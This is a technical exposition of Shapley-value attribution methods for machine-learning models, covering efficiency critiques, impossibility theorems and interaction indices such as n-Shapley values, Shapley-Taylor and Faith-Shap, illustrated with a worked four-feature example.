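The pair terms still sum to 6 for each of features 1 and 2, and to 0 for each of features 3 and 4. Every semivalue therefore gives the new model the same scores as the old one, although their interactions differ. Fried proves that such rearrangements, in which gains and losses alternate around a cycle of four features, generate everything that the semivalues miss. With three features or fewer, no such cycle exists, so the semivalues together miss nothing.

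How much this matters depends on the model. On Fried's measure of how visible a game is to the semivalues, classical applications such as dividing airport landing fees mostly score above 0.90, and a random game scores 0.089. Fried concludes that the Shapley value's good record comes from unrepresentative problems. That may be right, but a trained model is not a random game either, and we cannot tell from these two figures where it would fall between them.

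### What can still be recovered

Under the equal-split rule, a single-feature term goes entirely to its own feature. The Shapley value therefore has recovery up to order 1, meaning that if the model has no interactions, each feature's score equals its term. It also has top-term recovery for single features, because a feature receives nothing from sets that don't contain it.

Recovery up to order 1 is the first case of the theorem about generalized additive models mentioned earlier. It covers more than linear models, since each feature's effect may follow any curve. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* checks this on real data by training a model without interactions on a travel dataset, then computing approximate Shapley values with a standard software package that was given no information about the model's form. For the feature shown, the scores for the test cases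 lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned for it.

The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how many models have almost no interactions. The same study compared four kinds of classifier on four small tabular datasets. The additive models without interactions were fairly competitive in accuracy, though on the more complex datasets some model with interactions usually did slightly better. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by the most similar training examples, tended to be less accurate than the additive model but had very strong interactions. So a user cannot assume that a model has no interactions because the task is simple, and the Shapley values do not show when interactions are present.

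### When features do the same job

Efficiency has its critics too. One objection concerns features that duplicate each other's work. Take the model

x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

at (1,1) with baseline (0,0). For inputs of 0 and 1 it equals max(x₁,x₂), the model from the discussion of OR interactions that outputs 1 if at least one feature is present. Its Möbius scores are 1, 1 and −1, so the Shapley value gives each feature 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that this undervalues both features, and they blame efficiency.

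Their argument begins with the reason for efficiency in game theory. If cooperation always benefits players who want to earn as much as possible, they will all join together, and it makes sense to divide exactly what the full group earns. This condition holds when the game is convex, which means that a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group inside it. In a convex game, the Shapley value also gives every group of players at least what it could earn by itself. No efficient rule can do that in the two-feature model, because each feature would need at least 1 and there is only 1 to share.

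Chang and colleagues then rewrite the Shapley value to show where the reduction comes from. For two features i and j and a set T that contains neither, define their joint effect as

I(i,j;T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is the amount by which j's presence changes what i adds to T. The Shapley value of i equals v({i}) plus a weighted sum of its joint effects with the other features. Chang and colleagues prove that a game is convex exactly when no joint effect is negative, so only in non-convex games can a joint effect pull a feature's score down. The shared model is convex because none of its Möbius scores is negative, and the objection doesn't apply to it. (Convexity does not bring back the lost interaction terms, however. Fried proves that from four players on, there are different convex games on which all semivalues agree.)

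A larger example makes the complaint more vivid:

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

All inputs are 1 and all baseline values are 0. Feature 8 can raise the output by 7 on its own and feature 4 by only 4, but feature 4 has the higher Shapley value, 3.25 compared with 2.5. This is because three other features could supply the first 6 units of feature 8's contribution just as well, so credit for those units is split among all four features. Only 1 unit of feature 4's contribution is split this way.

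Chang and colleagues propose a remedy called Aggregated Positive Interactions. It keeps v({i}) and the positive joint effects, with the same weights, and replaces every negative joint effect with 0. This changes nothing in a convex game. In the two-feature model, each feature now scores 1. In the larger example, feature 8 scores 7 and feature 4 scores 4.

Under the new rule, the scores no longer sum to the change in the output. In the two-feature model they sum to 2, although the output rises by only 1. In the larger example the eight scores sum to 32, although the output rises by 11. The rule also breaks linearity. It gives each feature 1 on x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and 1/2 on x₁x₂, so linearity would require 1.5 on the sum of the two models, x₁ + x₂, but the rule gives 1. A feature that does nothing still gets 0, as the null-player axiom requires, but so can a feature that lowers the output. In the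 model x₁ − 2x₁x₂ at (1,1), feature 2 changes the output from 1 to −1 and gets 0. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that dropping negative effects can misrepresent a feature where a fall in the output is meaningful, as in regression.

Their experiments covered two image classifiers and a language model that classifies film reviews. They divided each image into 400 patches and treated each patch as a feature. To test a ranking, they inserted the patches in order of score, highest first, until the classifier's output probabilities nearly matched those for the whole image. The new rule needed about 203 patches on average. An approximate Shapley value needed 282, KernelSHAP (another way to estimate Shapley values) 272, and Integrated Gradients 343. In a negative review, the approximate Shapley value highlighted only "hardly be", while the new rule highlighted "can hardly be taken seriously on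 any level".

A reduction of about a quarter compared with KernelSHAP is useful for finding a small set of patches that supports the decision. But the test uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot show any harm from a wrong total. It also measures how soon the decision returns as features are added to an image, which suits a rule designed to credit features for what they can add. A second test measured the classifier's output after adding the top 30% of patches or removing the bottom 30%, and KernelSHAP sometimes did better. Chang and colleagues suggest that errors in their gradient-based approximation may be responsible.

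Il Idrissi and colleagues make a good case in defense of efficiency. They hold that it is the one property an attribution must have, because it ties the scores to the quantity being explained. They are much less attached to the other axioms, and they warn that ideas from cooperative games may mislead when the players are features. That warning applies to the argument about convexity, because features do not choose whether to join a coalition and so cannot leave one to earn more alone.

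The ranking in the larger example also makes sense if a feature's importance is measured by how much the output falls when it is removed. Removing feature 8 lowers the output by only 1, because another feature contributes 6 in its place, while removing feature 4 lowers it by 3. The new rule instead ranks features by what each could do on its own, and the Shapley value averages over all the situations in between. Neither ranking is an error, and the choice between them depends on the purpose of the explanation.

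The undervaluation also comes from having only one number per feature. The Möbius scores of the two-feature model are efficient and give each feature its full 1, with the overlap as a separate score of −1 for the pair. Without an entry for the pair, that −1 must either be subtracted from the features' own scores or be left out of the total.

Other critics disagree about which axiom to give up. Li and colleagues find that the Shapley value does not always reliably identify the players that contribute positively, and they trace the problem to linearity. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* instead rejects completeness as too restrictive and keeps only linearity from the usual axioms.

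### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general challenge. It proves that if a method is complete (efficient) and linear, and the class of possible models is moderately rich, someone who uses the scores to infer how the model behaves may do no better than random guessing. Neural networks easily meet the richness condition. The theorem applies to Integrated Gradients and to SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for explaining models with Shapley values.

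Adding the term 30(x₁ − x₁²) to the shared model shows how such a failure can arise. The term is 0 when x₁ is 0 or 1, so the new model has the same output as the original on all sixteen mixed inputs, and therefore the same value function and Shapley values. But when x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1 and the other features stay at 1, the original model's output rises from 25 to 27.2, while the new model's falls from 25 to 23.9.

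Feature 1 has a score of 10 in both models, but a small increase in x₁ raises the output only in the first. Anyone who predicts the direction from the scores must give the same answer for both models, and so will be wrong about one of them. Guessing at random doesn't help, because someone who answers "up" with probability p is right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. Replacing 30 with 22 makes the slope of the output in x₁ zero at the input, but the score is still 10.

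This is why the class of models has to be rich enough to contain models that behave differently near the input but whose differences elsewhere make their scores agree. A class of only linear models can't contain such models, because each feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its input and baseline values, and dividing by that difference gives the coefficient.

The failure affects questions that people ask in practice. One is recourse, where an applicant refused a loan wants to know which change in their circumstances would lead to approval. A positive score for income does not guarantee that a higher income would help. Another is whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a watermark that appears in many training images of one class. The model may still use the watermark even if its score is 0.

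This failure differs from the loss of interaction terms. The original model and the one with the added term have the same value function, and therefore the same Möbius scores, so even full identifiability would not distinguish them. A score computed from v can depend only on the model's outputs when each feature is set to its input or baseline value, not on its outputs at other feature values.

The theorem concerns what a user can conclude from the scores of a method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That result would be much more damaging to the axioms, but completeness and linearity are compatible, since the Shapley value satisfies both. The theorem also describes only what can happen in a class of models, so the scores may still be informative for some models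 in the class.

It also does not affect the direct ways of answering such questions. For very small changes, the gradient at the input gives the answer. For larger ones, a user can change the feature and run the model once more, as with x₁ = 1.1 above. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore advise people to define the task first, and they find that repeated evaluation of the model can then do better than elaborate attribution methods.

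A defender of the Shapley value can accept all of this and reply that Shapley values divide up the difference between two outputs, which they do correctly in both versions of the shared model. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* points out that, contrary to popular belief, they do not depend on the neighbourhood of the input and are not a local approximation of the model. I think this reply works as a defence of the mathematics.

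 It offers less comfort to the loan applicant, who was told that income contributed 10 points and will naturally take that as advice.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result and contrasts it with that of Bilodeau and colleagues, which requires a rich class of models. The theorems in *Sum-of-Parts* show that scores for separate features fail even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead.

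## The Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values

The Shapley value has no entry for interactions. The Shapley interaction index extends it by also scoring pairs and larger sets. Game theorists developed this index long before machine learning researchers needed it. According to *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, by Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, Owen defined it for pairs of players, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch extended it to sets of any size.

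Grabisch and Roubens derived the index from axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999). They start by observing that two players who earn little separately and a lot together have a reason to cooperate. Comparing v({i,j}) with v({i}) + v({j}) shows this only when no other player is present, so the index averages the comparison over all the sets of players that the two could join.

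### A set as one player

The previous section defined the joint effect of two features. The same idea works for a set S of any size and a set U that shares no feature with it:

I(S;U) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(U ∪ L), summed over all L ⊆ S

For a single feature, this is the amount it adds to U. When U is empty, it is the Möbius score of S. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of the joint effects:

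SII(S) = Σ [|U|! (n − |S| − |U|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!] · I(S;U), summed over all U that share no feature with S

The fraction again comes from random orders. If we treat the features of S as one block and shuffle it with the other n − |S| features, the fraction is the probability that the features ahead of the block are exactly those in U.

In the shared model, we treat the pair {1,2} as one block and shuffle it with features 3 and 4. The joint effect is 6 if at most one of those two features comes before the block, and 24 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 18 if both do. The block comes last in a third of the orders, so the pair's score is 6 · 2/3 + 18 · 1/3 = 10.

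The same picture gives the weights on the Möbius scores. I(S;U) is the sum of d(T) over all sets T that consist of S and some features from U. So d(T) counts in exactly those orders where the block comes after every other feature of T. The block and those |T| − |S| features are equally likely to come last, and therefore

w(S,T) = 1/(|T| − |S| + 1) if S ⊆ T, and 0 otherwise

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld interpret this as an equal division of T's Möbius score among S, counted as one player, and the remaining members of T. This is correct for one S at a time, but each choice of S divides the score differently. The pair {1,2} shares the 12 units equally with 3 and 4, while the pair {1,3} shares the same 12 units equally with 2 and 4. Each pair receives 4 units.

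### The recursive axiom

Grabisch and Roubens begin with three axioms that resemble Shapley's. Linearity and symmetry carry over directly from features to sets. The dummy axiom requires that if feature i adds the same amount, v({i}), to every set, then i scores v({i}) by itself and any larger set that contains it scores 0.

They prove that an index with these three properties is a weighted sum of the joint effects of S, with weights that depend only on the sizes of the sets. Many indices have this form, including the Möbius score, which puts all the weight on the empty U. They single out one index by requiring the single-feature scores to be Shapley values and adding a recursive axiom, which has two equivalent versions.

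*A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) explains one version, which treats the interaction among three players as the interaction of two of them with the third present, minus their interaction with the third absent. For a pair, the same rule takes the difference between two Shapley values. In the shared model, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 4 + 6 + 12/3 = 14 if feature 2 is always present, and 4 if feature 2 is always absent. The score of {1,2} is the difference, 10.

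*An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) describes the other version as expressing the interaction of a set through the interactions of its subsets. Merging features 1 and 2 gives the combined feature a Shapley value of 12 + 12/3 = 16. Subtracting the value each has without the other, 4 and 2, again leaves 10.

*Faith-Shap* calls the axiom less "natural" than the others, because it only ensures uniqueness and may prevent other properties from holding. Fujimoto and colleagues call it "tailor-made" and replace it with a condition on partnerships, which are sets of features that have no effect until all their members are present. The condition requires a partnership's score to equal the score it would get if we merged it into a single feature.

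The weights follow easily from this condition. In the single-term model for T, every subset S of T is a partnership. Merging S leaves |T| − |S| + 1 interchangeable features, which share the 1 unit equally, so S scores 1/(|T| − |S| + 1). Any set with a feature outside T scores 0 by the dummy axiom, and linearity extends the result to all models. The partnership condition seems a better foundation than the recursion because it directly defines what it means to treat a set as one player. However, it fixes each set's score separately and does not constrain the sum of the scores.

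### Why the scores sum to 54

At order 2, the index gives the shared model these scores:

| Set | Own term | Share of larger terms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | 3 + 3 | 10 |
| {2} | 2 | 3 + 3 | 8 |
| {3} | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| {4} | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| {1,2} | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| each of the other five pairs | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The single-feature scores sum to 24 and the pair scores to 30, so the total is 54 instead of 24. The single-feature scores are Shapley values, which already sum to the full 24 without the pair scores.

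The test on the weights shows that this happens in general. For a term with t ≥ 2 features, each single feature receives 1/t of the term, which adds up to all of it. Each of the t(t − 1)/2 pairs also receives 1/(t − 1), which adds another t/2. The column for the term therefore sums to 1 + t/2, while efficiency requires 1. The columns for the pair and the four-feature term sum to 2 and 3, so the total is 4 + 2 + 6 · 2 + 12 · 3 = 54. Scoring larger sets increases the excess, and at order 4 the scores sum to 90.

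Deleting the four-way term leaves 1 + 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₂. The pair {1,2} gets 6, but features 1 and 2 get 7 and 5 instead of 4 and 2, because each also receives half of the pair's 6. So the index fails recovery up to order 2, even on a model with no terms above order 2. It does have top-term recovery, since w(S,S) = 1 and a set receives nothing from terms that do not contain it.

Grabisch and Roubens wanted their index to measure how strongly players interact, and 10 is a sensible answer for features 1 and 2, whose joint effect is sometimes 6 and sometimes 18. The scores are misleading only if read as shares of the prediction, but that is a common way to read an attribution. *SHAP-IQ* describes efficiency as a desirable property in machine learning that the index lacks.

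### The Banzhaf interaction index and merged features

The Banzhaf interaction index extends the Banzhaf value from single features to sets, and it isn't efficient either. For a set S, it gives equal weight to every subset of the features outside S, which is equivalent to including each of those features independently with probability 1/2. The Möbius score of a set T containing S counts only when all |T| − |S| of its other features are present, so its weight is 1/2^(|T|−|S|).

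On the shared model, the Banzhaf index gives the single features scores of 8.5, 6.5, 1.5 and 1.5. It gives the pair {1,2} a score of 6 + 12/4 = 9 and every other pair a score of 3, for a total of 42. Without the four-way term, features 1 and 2 score 7 and 5, and their pair scores 6. These match the Shapley interaction index because both indices give a single feature half of any pair term that contains it. The Banzhaf index therefore also has top-term recovery and nothing stronger.

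Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, argue that this index is the right one for explaining models. They replace efficiency with generalized 2-efficiency, a condition on the scores when two features are merged into one. Suppose that features 3 and 4 are the month and day of a date. The date could also be stored as a single feature without adding information, and the condition requires that feature's score to equal the sum of the scores for month and day. The same must hold when month, day and date are each joined with the same other features, so the scores of {1,3} and {1,4} must sum to the score of feature 1 paired with the date.

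The Banzhaf index meets this condition. The merged date scores 12/4 = 3, the sum of the 1.5 each that the month and the day scored separately. Merging feature 1 with the date gives a score of 12/2 = 6, the sum of their separate scores of 3. The Shapley value gives the month and the day 3 each but the merged date only 12/3 = 4, so a change in the data format would reduce their combined credit by a third.

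Patel and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf interaction index is the only one that satisfies generalized 2-efficiency and three other axioms:

- Symmetry.
- The limit condition: the set of all features scores exactly its Möbius score.
- Monotonicity: if the joint effects of S are at least as large in one model as in another for every U, and larger for some U, then S scores higher in the first model. If they are all equal, S scores the same in both.

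The single-term model for T shows where the powers of two come from. Suppose S is a proper subset of T, i is a feature in S, and j is a feature in T but not in S. By symmetry, S scores the same if we replace i with j. By generalized 2-efficiency, the two scores sum to the score of the set with i and j merged, in a term with one feature fewer. So each additional feature in T halves the score of S, starting from 1 when S = T.

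No rule for single features can satisfy this condition along with efficiency and symmetry. In a single-term model with three features, efficiency and symmetry give each feature 1/3. If we merge two of them, the merged feature gets 1/2, not the 2/3 that the two had together. One of the three properties must be dropped, and efficiency is a reasonable choice for someone who worries about arbitrary data formats.

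But the protection is partial. It covers only the features that someone merges, and merging features 3 and 4 raises feature 1's Banzhaf value from 8.5 to 10. The condition also conflicts with full recovery. Features 1 and 2 have Möbius scores of 4 and 2, but a feature that combines them has a Möbius score of 12, because their interaction is now part of a single feature's own effect. That seems a correct description of the merged model, so I would not count it against the Möbius score. (Patel and colleagues also derive their index as the best local approximation of the model by a polynomial of limited order.)

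### Restoring the sum with Bernoulli numbers

n-Shapley values keep the Shapley interaction index for the largest sets they score and correct the smaller ones so that everything adds up. They come from *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, by Bordt and von Luxburg. The n in the name is the order of the scheme, written k here because n already stands for the number of features. At order k, a set S of at most k features scores

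Φ(S) = Σ B(|K|) · SII(S ∪ K), summed over all K that share no feature with S and have |S| + |K| ≤ k

The sum includes the empty K, which contributes SII(S). The coefficients are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin B(0) = 1, B(1) = −1/2, B(2) = 1/6, B(3) = 0 and B(4) = −1/30.

At order 1, the formula returns the Shapley values. At order 2, it keeps the pair scores unchanged and subtracts from each feature's Shapley value half the score of every pair that contains it. In the shared model, the pairs that contain feature 1 score 10, 4 and 4, so feature 1, whose Shapley value is 10, gets 10 − 9 = 1. Feature 2 gets 8 − 9 = −1, and features 3 and 4 get 3 − 6 = −3 each. The single features sum to −6 and the pairs to 30, so the total is 24.

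The total is right because each pair's score is added once and half of it is subtracted from each of the pair's two features. These changes cancel, which leaves the sum of the Shapley values. Order 3 likewise adds each triple's score once, subtracts half of it from each of the three pairs inside the triple, and adds a sixth of it to each of the three features, for a net change of 1 − 3/2 + 3/6 = 0. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the Bernoulli numbers make the changes cancel at every order.

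| Order | {1} | {2} | {3} and {4}, each | {1,2} | Other pairs, each | Triples, each | {1,2,3,4} | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 3 | not scored | not scored | not scored | not scored | 24 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 10 | 4 | not scored | not scored | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 6 | not scored | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 24 |

At order 4, the scores are the Möbius scores. In general, n-Shapley values reproduce the full Möbius list when the order equals the number of features.

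### Negative scores for features that do no harm

The order-2 scores are hard to interpret one at a time. Features 3 and 4 have no effect alone and never lower the output, yet each scores −3. Feature 2 raises the output by at least 2 whichever other features are present, yet it scores −1. A loan applicant who saw these scores would conclude that three of the four features had counted against them.

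The negative scores compensate for generous scores elsewhere. The 12 units of the four-way term have no entry at order 2, so each of the six pairs receives 4 of them, which makes 24. The single features then have to give back 12, or 3 each. For a term with t features, a single feature's share at order 2 is 1/t − 1/2. This is 0 for a pair and negative for every larger term, and it approaches −1/2 as t grows. (The general formula that the paper prints for such shares appears to contain a misprint in its binomial coefficient. It gives 1/12 for a single feature and a four-feature term at order 2, whereas the paper's own definition gives −1/4.)

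The scores make more sense when each feature is read together with its pairs. If we give half of every pair's score to each of its members, feature 3 gets −3 + (4 + 4 + 4)/2 = 3, its Shapley value. Bordt and von Luxburg use this identity in their charts. They draw a bar for each feature and stack its share of every interaction on top, coloured by order, so that the positive and negative parts sum to the Shapley value. The chart shows how much of a feature's score comes from interactions but, as they point out, it generally cannot show which features interact.

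This makes the scheme usable, but enforcing efficiency has not made the individual scores more accurate. The Shapley interaction index gives feature 3 a score of 3 when its true term is 0, and the corrected score of −3 is just as far off.

### Recovery up to order k

The corrections do much better when the model has no terms above the order of the scheme. Without the four-way term, the corrected values equal the model's terms. Feature 1 gets 7 − 6/2 = 4, feature 2 gets 5 − 6/2 = 2, and the pair's value stays at 6.

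The same holds at every order k, by the first section's theorem on models that are sums of functions of at most k features each. In that theorem, an absent feature takes values drawn from a dataset, and the model's output is averaged over those values. A single baseline is the special case of a dataset with one entry.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that such a model has no Möbius scores above order k. Let S be a set with more than k features. Each function in the sum is unaffected by the presence of at least one feature of S, so the terms in the alternating sum that defines d(S) cancel in pairs, as in the section on the Möbius score.

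The other part shows that a set S takes nothing from a larger term T as long as T has at most k features. Write m for |T| − |S|. The score of S collects d(T) once through SII(S), then again, with Bernoulli coefficients, through every set between S and T. Adding up the shares gives

w(S,T) = Σ C(m,j) · B(j)/(m − j + 1), summed over j from 0 to m

where C(m,j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m additional features. For m = 1, this is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. For m = 2, it is 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/6 = 0. The sum is 0 for every m ≥ 1, and this is in fact how mathematicians define the Bernoulli numbers.

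If T has more than k features, the scheme does not score all the sets between S and T, so the sum stops early and usually leaves a remainder. For a single feature and the four-way term at order 2, only j = 0 and j = 1 remain, which gives 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. Multiplying this by 12 gives the −3 that features 3 and 4 received.

We can check for higher-order interactions by raising the order. If the scores change, the model must have interactions above the lower order. Bordt and von Luxburg recommend n-Shapley values for this purpose. If the scores stay the same between two neighbouring orders, that is weaker evidence that the model has no such interactions, because terms can cancel. For example, if we gave each of the four triples in the shared model a term of −6, every triple would score −6 + 12/2 = 0. Orders 2 and 3 would then agree, even though the model would have terms of order 3 and 4.

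### How much interaction trained classifiers contain

Whether the theorem applies depends on the interactions in real models. Bordt and von Luxburg published measurements of these interactions in 2023 for the four kinds of classifier from the previous section. They averaged the orders of the interaction terms, weighting each term by its absolute size. A model without interactions scores 1 on this measure, while the shared model, at our one input, would score (4 · 1 + 2 · 1 + 6 · 2 + 12 · 4)/24 = 2.75.

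The results varied widely between classifiers and datasets. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, had some interactions. A random forest that predicted income from census data relied on very high-order interactions, as did the nearest-neighbour classifiers.

An average can be high without any single large interaction. For one prediction of the nearest-neighbour classifier on the travel data, the terms included 0.25 for one feature, 0.068 for one pair, and −0.014 for one set of four features. Ten features form 210 sets of four, so many small terms can add up to a large part of the whole.

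For a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the income data, people of the same age received noticeably different single-feature scores for age at order 1, because each score also contained shares of age's interactions with other features. The spread shrank as the order rose, and at order 10, which equals the number of features, the score depended on age alone.

For classifiers like these, a user who stops at pairs cannot count on recovering the model's terms, and the scores for single features and pairs will include parts of terms that involve three or more features. The 2023 measurements cover only small tabular datasets with at most ten features and no neural networks, so they give little indication of how large these parts are in the models that most need explaining.

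## The Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap

At order 2, n-Shapley values assigned the pairs twice the 12 units of the shared model's four-way term and subtracted the excess from the single features. The Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap distribute the 12 units differently. Both are efficient, and both have recovery up to order k, by the theorem on additive models from the first section. They return the same scores on a model with no terms above order k, so any disagreement between them comes from terms above that order.

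### Shapley-Taylor keeps the small terms exact

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, by Dhamdhere, Agarwal and Sundararajan, defines the index with one rule for sets of exactly k features and another for smaller sets. A set of fewer than k features gets its Möbius score. For a set S of exactly k features, we put all n features in random order and let U be the features that come before every member of S. The score is the average of the joint effect I(S;U) over all orders:

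STI(S) = (k/n) Σ I(S;U) / C(n−1,|U|), summed over all U that share no feature with S

C(a,b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. When k = 1, the rule for smaller sets never applies and the index is the Shapley value.

The Shapley interaction index also averages joint effects over random orders, but it shuffles S as one block. The Shapley-Taylor index shuffles the members of S separately, so it is less likely that many other features come before all of them. In the shared model, the pair {1,2} has a joint effect of 18 if features 3 and 4 both come before it and 6 otherwise. The pair comes last in a third of the orders when shuffled as a block, but in only a sixth when its members are shuffled separately. Its Shapley-Taylor score is therefore 6 · 5/6 + 18 · 1/6 = 8. Every other pair has a joint effect of 12 when its members come last and 0 otherwise, so it scores 2.

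The order-2 scores are 4, 2, 0 and 0 for the single features, 8 for {1,2} and 2 for each of the other five pairs. They sum to 24. The single-feature scores equal the model's own terms for those features, and the 12 units of the four-way term are split equally among the six pairs.

This pattern holds for every model. In the single-term model for T, the joint effect I(S;U) is 1 exactly when S consists of the last k members of T, and each subset of k members is equally likely to come last. The weights are

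- for |S| < k: w(S,T) = 1 if S = T, and 0 otherwise
- for |S| = k: w(S,T) = 1/C(|T|,k) if S ⊆ T, and 0 otherwise

(The summary table in Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld has 1/|T| in place of 1/C(|T|,k), which would make the scores of the shared model sum to 27. Their text gives the correct weight.)

"Taylor" in the name refers to a series expansion. Suppose that each feature of the shared model is present with probability t, independently of the others. A term counts only when all its features are present, so the expected value of v is g(t) = 6t + 6t² + 12t⁴. We can expand g around t = 0, stop after the first derivative, and write the rest as an exact remainder:

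g(1) = g(0) + g′(0) + ∫ (1 − t) g″(t) dt, integrated from 0 to 1

The first derivative at 0 is 6, the sum of the single-feature scores. The remainder is 18, the sum of the pair scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that this correspondence holds for each individual set of features and at every order. The expansion uses a polynomial built from v, so the model itself does not need to be differentiable.

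### The interaction distribution axiom

Dhamdhere and colleagues add the interaction distribution axiom to linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. It requires that, in the single-term model for T, every proper subset of T with fewer than k features scores 0. An interaction among more than k features can therefore be assigned only to sets of the maximum size, k.

With this axiom, the proof of uniqueness takes a few lines. In the single-term model for T, the dummy axiom gives 0 to every set with a feature outside T. If T has at most k features, the new axiom gives 0 to all its proper subsets, so T gets 1 by efficiency. If T has more than k features, only its subsets of size k can have nonzero values. These values are equal by symmetry and sum to 1 by efficiency, so each is 1/C(|T|,k). Linearity extends the result to all models.

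Recovery up to order k needs only the part of the proof about small T. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make the same distinction when they note that their baseline test for order-k schemes is weaker than interaction distribution. The interaction distribution axiom also forbids giving single features, or any other small sets, a share of a large interaction. They call a scheme that satisfies this restriction "top-distributing".

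### Faith-Shap as a best fit

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar begin *Faith-Shap* from a different property of the Möbius scores. Adding up the Möbius scores of all sets inside S gives v(S) exactly, for every S. A scheme that stops at order k usually has too few scores to satisfy all of these equations, so Tsai and colleagues ask for the scores that come closest. They minimise

Σ μ(S) · [v(S) − Σ A(T)]²

where the inner sum runs over the scored sets T inside S. The outer sum runs over every S except the empty set and the full set, where the fit must be exact. The weights are

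μ(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n,|S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

These are the weights for which the best fit of order 1 returns the Shapley value. They are largest for very small and very large sets.

Efficiency holds because the fit is exact at the full set, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). Recovery up to order k also holds. If a model has no terms above order k, its own terms fit every v(S) with no error, and any other list has a larger weighted error whenever all the weights are positive.

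The other axioms determine these weights. Tsai and colleagues prove that the best fit treats features symmetrically only if μ depends on the size of S alone. The dummy axiom then fixes the relative weights of the different sizes. With three features and order 1, for example, only the weights for sets of one and two features remain to be determined. Consider the model x₁x₂, in which feature 3 does nothing. If single features weigh p each and pairs weigh q each, the best fit gives feature 3 a score of 0 only when p = q, and the formula for μ gives both sizes 1/3. By their main theorem, exactly one best-fit scheme satisfies the linearity, symmetry, efficiency and dummy axioms.

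Its scores have a closed form in terms of the Möbius scores:

A(S) = d(S) + (−1)^(k−|S|) · |S|/(k+|S|) · C(k,|S|) · Σ [C(|T|−1,k) / C(|T|+k−1,k+|S|)] · d(T)

summed over all T that contain S and have more than k features. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld do not include Faith-Shap in their list of schemes, but the formula puts it in their weighted family.

### The four-way term as a least-squares problem

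The shared model shows how the formula arises. The terms 4, 2 and 6 have order at most 2, so the fit reproduces them, and by linearity we can treat the four-way term separately. We scale this term to 1 unit, so the value function to fit is 1 when all four features are present and 0 otherwise.

All four features play the same role, so each single feature gets the same score a and each pair the same score b. Their sums give the fitted values:

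| Features present | Fitted value | True value | Weight per set | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | a | 0 | 1/4 | 4 |
| two | 2a + b | 0 | 1/8 | 6 |
| three | 3a + 3b | 0 | 1/4 | 4 |
| four | 4a + 6b | 1 | exact | 1 |

The quantity to minimise is

a² + (3/4)(2a + b)² + (3a + 3b)²

subject to 4a + 6b = 1. Substituting b = (1 − 4a)/6 turns this into

a² + (8a + 1)²/48 + (2a + 1)²/4

whose derivative is (20a + 4)/3. It is zero at a = −1/5, which gives b = 3/10.

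For a term of 12 units, each single feature therefore gets −2.4 and each pair gets 3.6. Adding the model's smaller terms gives 1.6, −0.4, −2.4 and −2.4 for the single features, 9.6 for {1,2} and 3.6 for every other pair. The single features sum to −3.6 and the pairs to 27.6, so the total is 24.

For a term with t > 2 features, Faith-Shap's closed form at order 2 gives each single feature a share of −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) and each pair a share of 6/(t(t + 1)). For three-way terms these shares are −1/6 and 1/2, the same as for n-Shapley values, but the two methods differ for terms with four or more features. As t grows, Faith-Shap's total share for single features approaches −2 and its total share for pairs approaches 3, while the corresponding totals for n-Shapley values grow without limit in magnitude.

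### How much freedom the two properties leave

n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all satisfy efficiency and recovery up to order k, so these two properties together do not determine a unique scheme. We can count the degrees of freedom they leave for linear schemes of order 2 on four features.

Such a scheme scores ten sets, and its table of weights has fifteen columns. Recovery up to order 2 fixes the ten columns for single features and pairs. The other five columns, for the four triples and the full set, each have ten weights that must sum to 1. Nine weights in each are therefore free, or 45 in total. The dummy axiom stops features outside T from receiving credit, which leaves six scored sets in each triple's column. Symmetry then gives the remaining single features in a column equal weights, does the same for the remaining pairs, and gives the four triples the same weights.

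| Requirements | Free weights |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and recovery up to order 2 | 45 |
| and the dummy axiom | 29 |
| and symmetry | 2 |
| and either interaction distribution or the best Shapley-weighted fit | 0 |

For n features and order k, (k − 1)(n − k) free parameters remain after imposing symmetry. This number is 0 at k = 1, which is Shapley's theorem, and at k = n, where the only possibility is the Möbius score. For 1 < k < n, a further choice is needed to determine the score.

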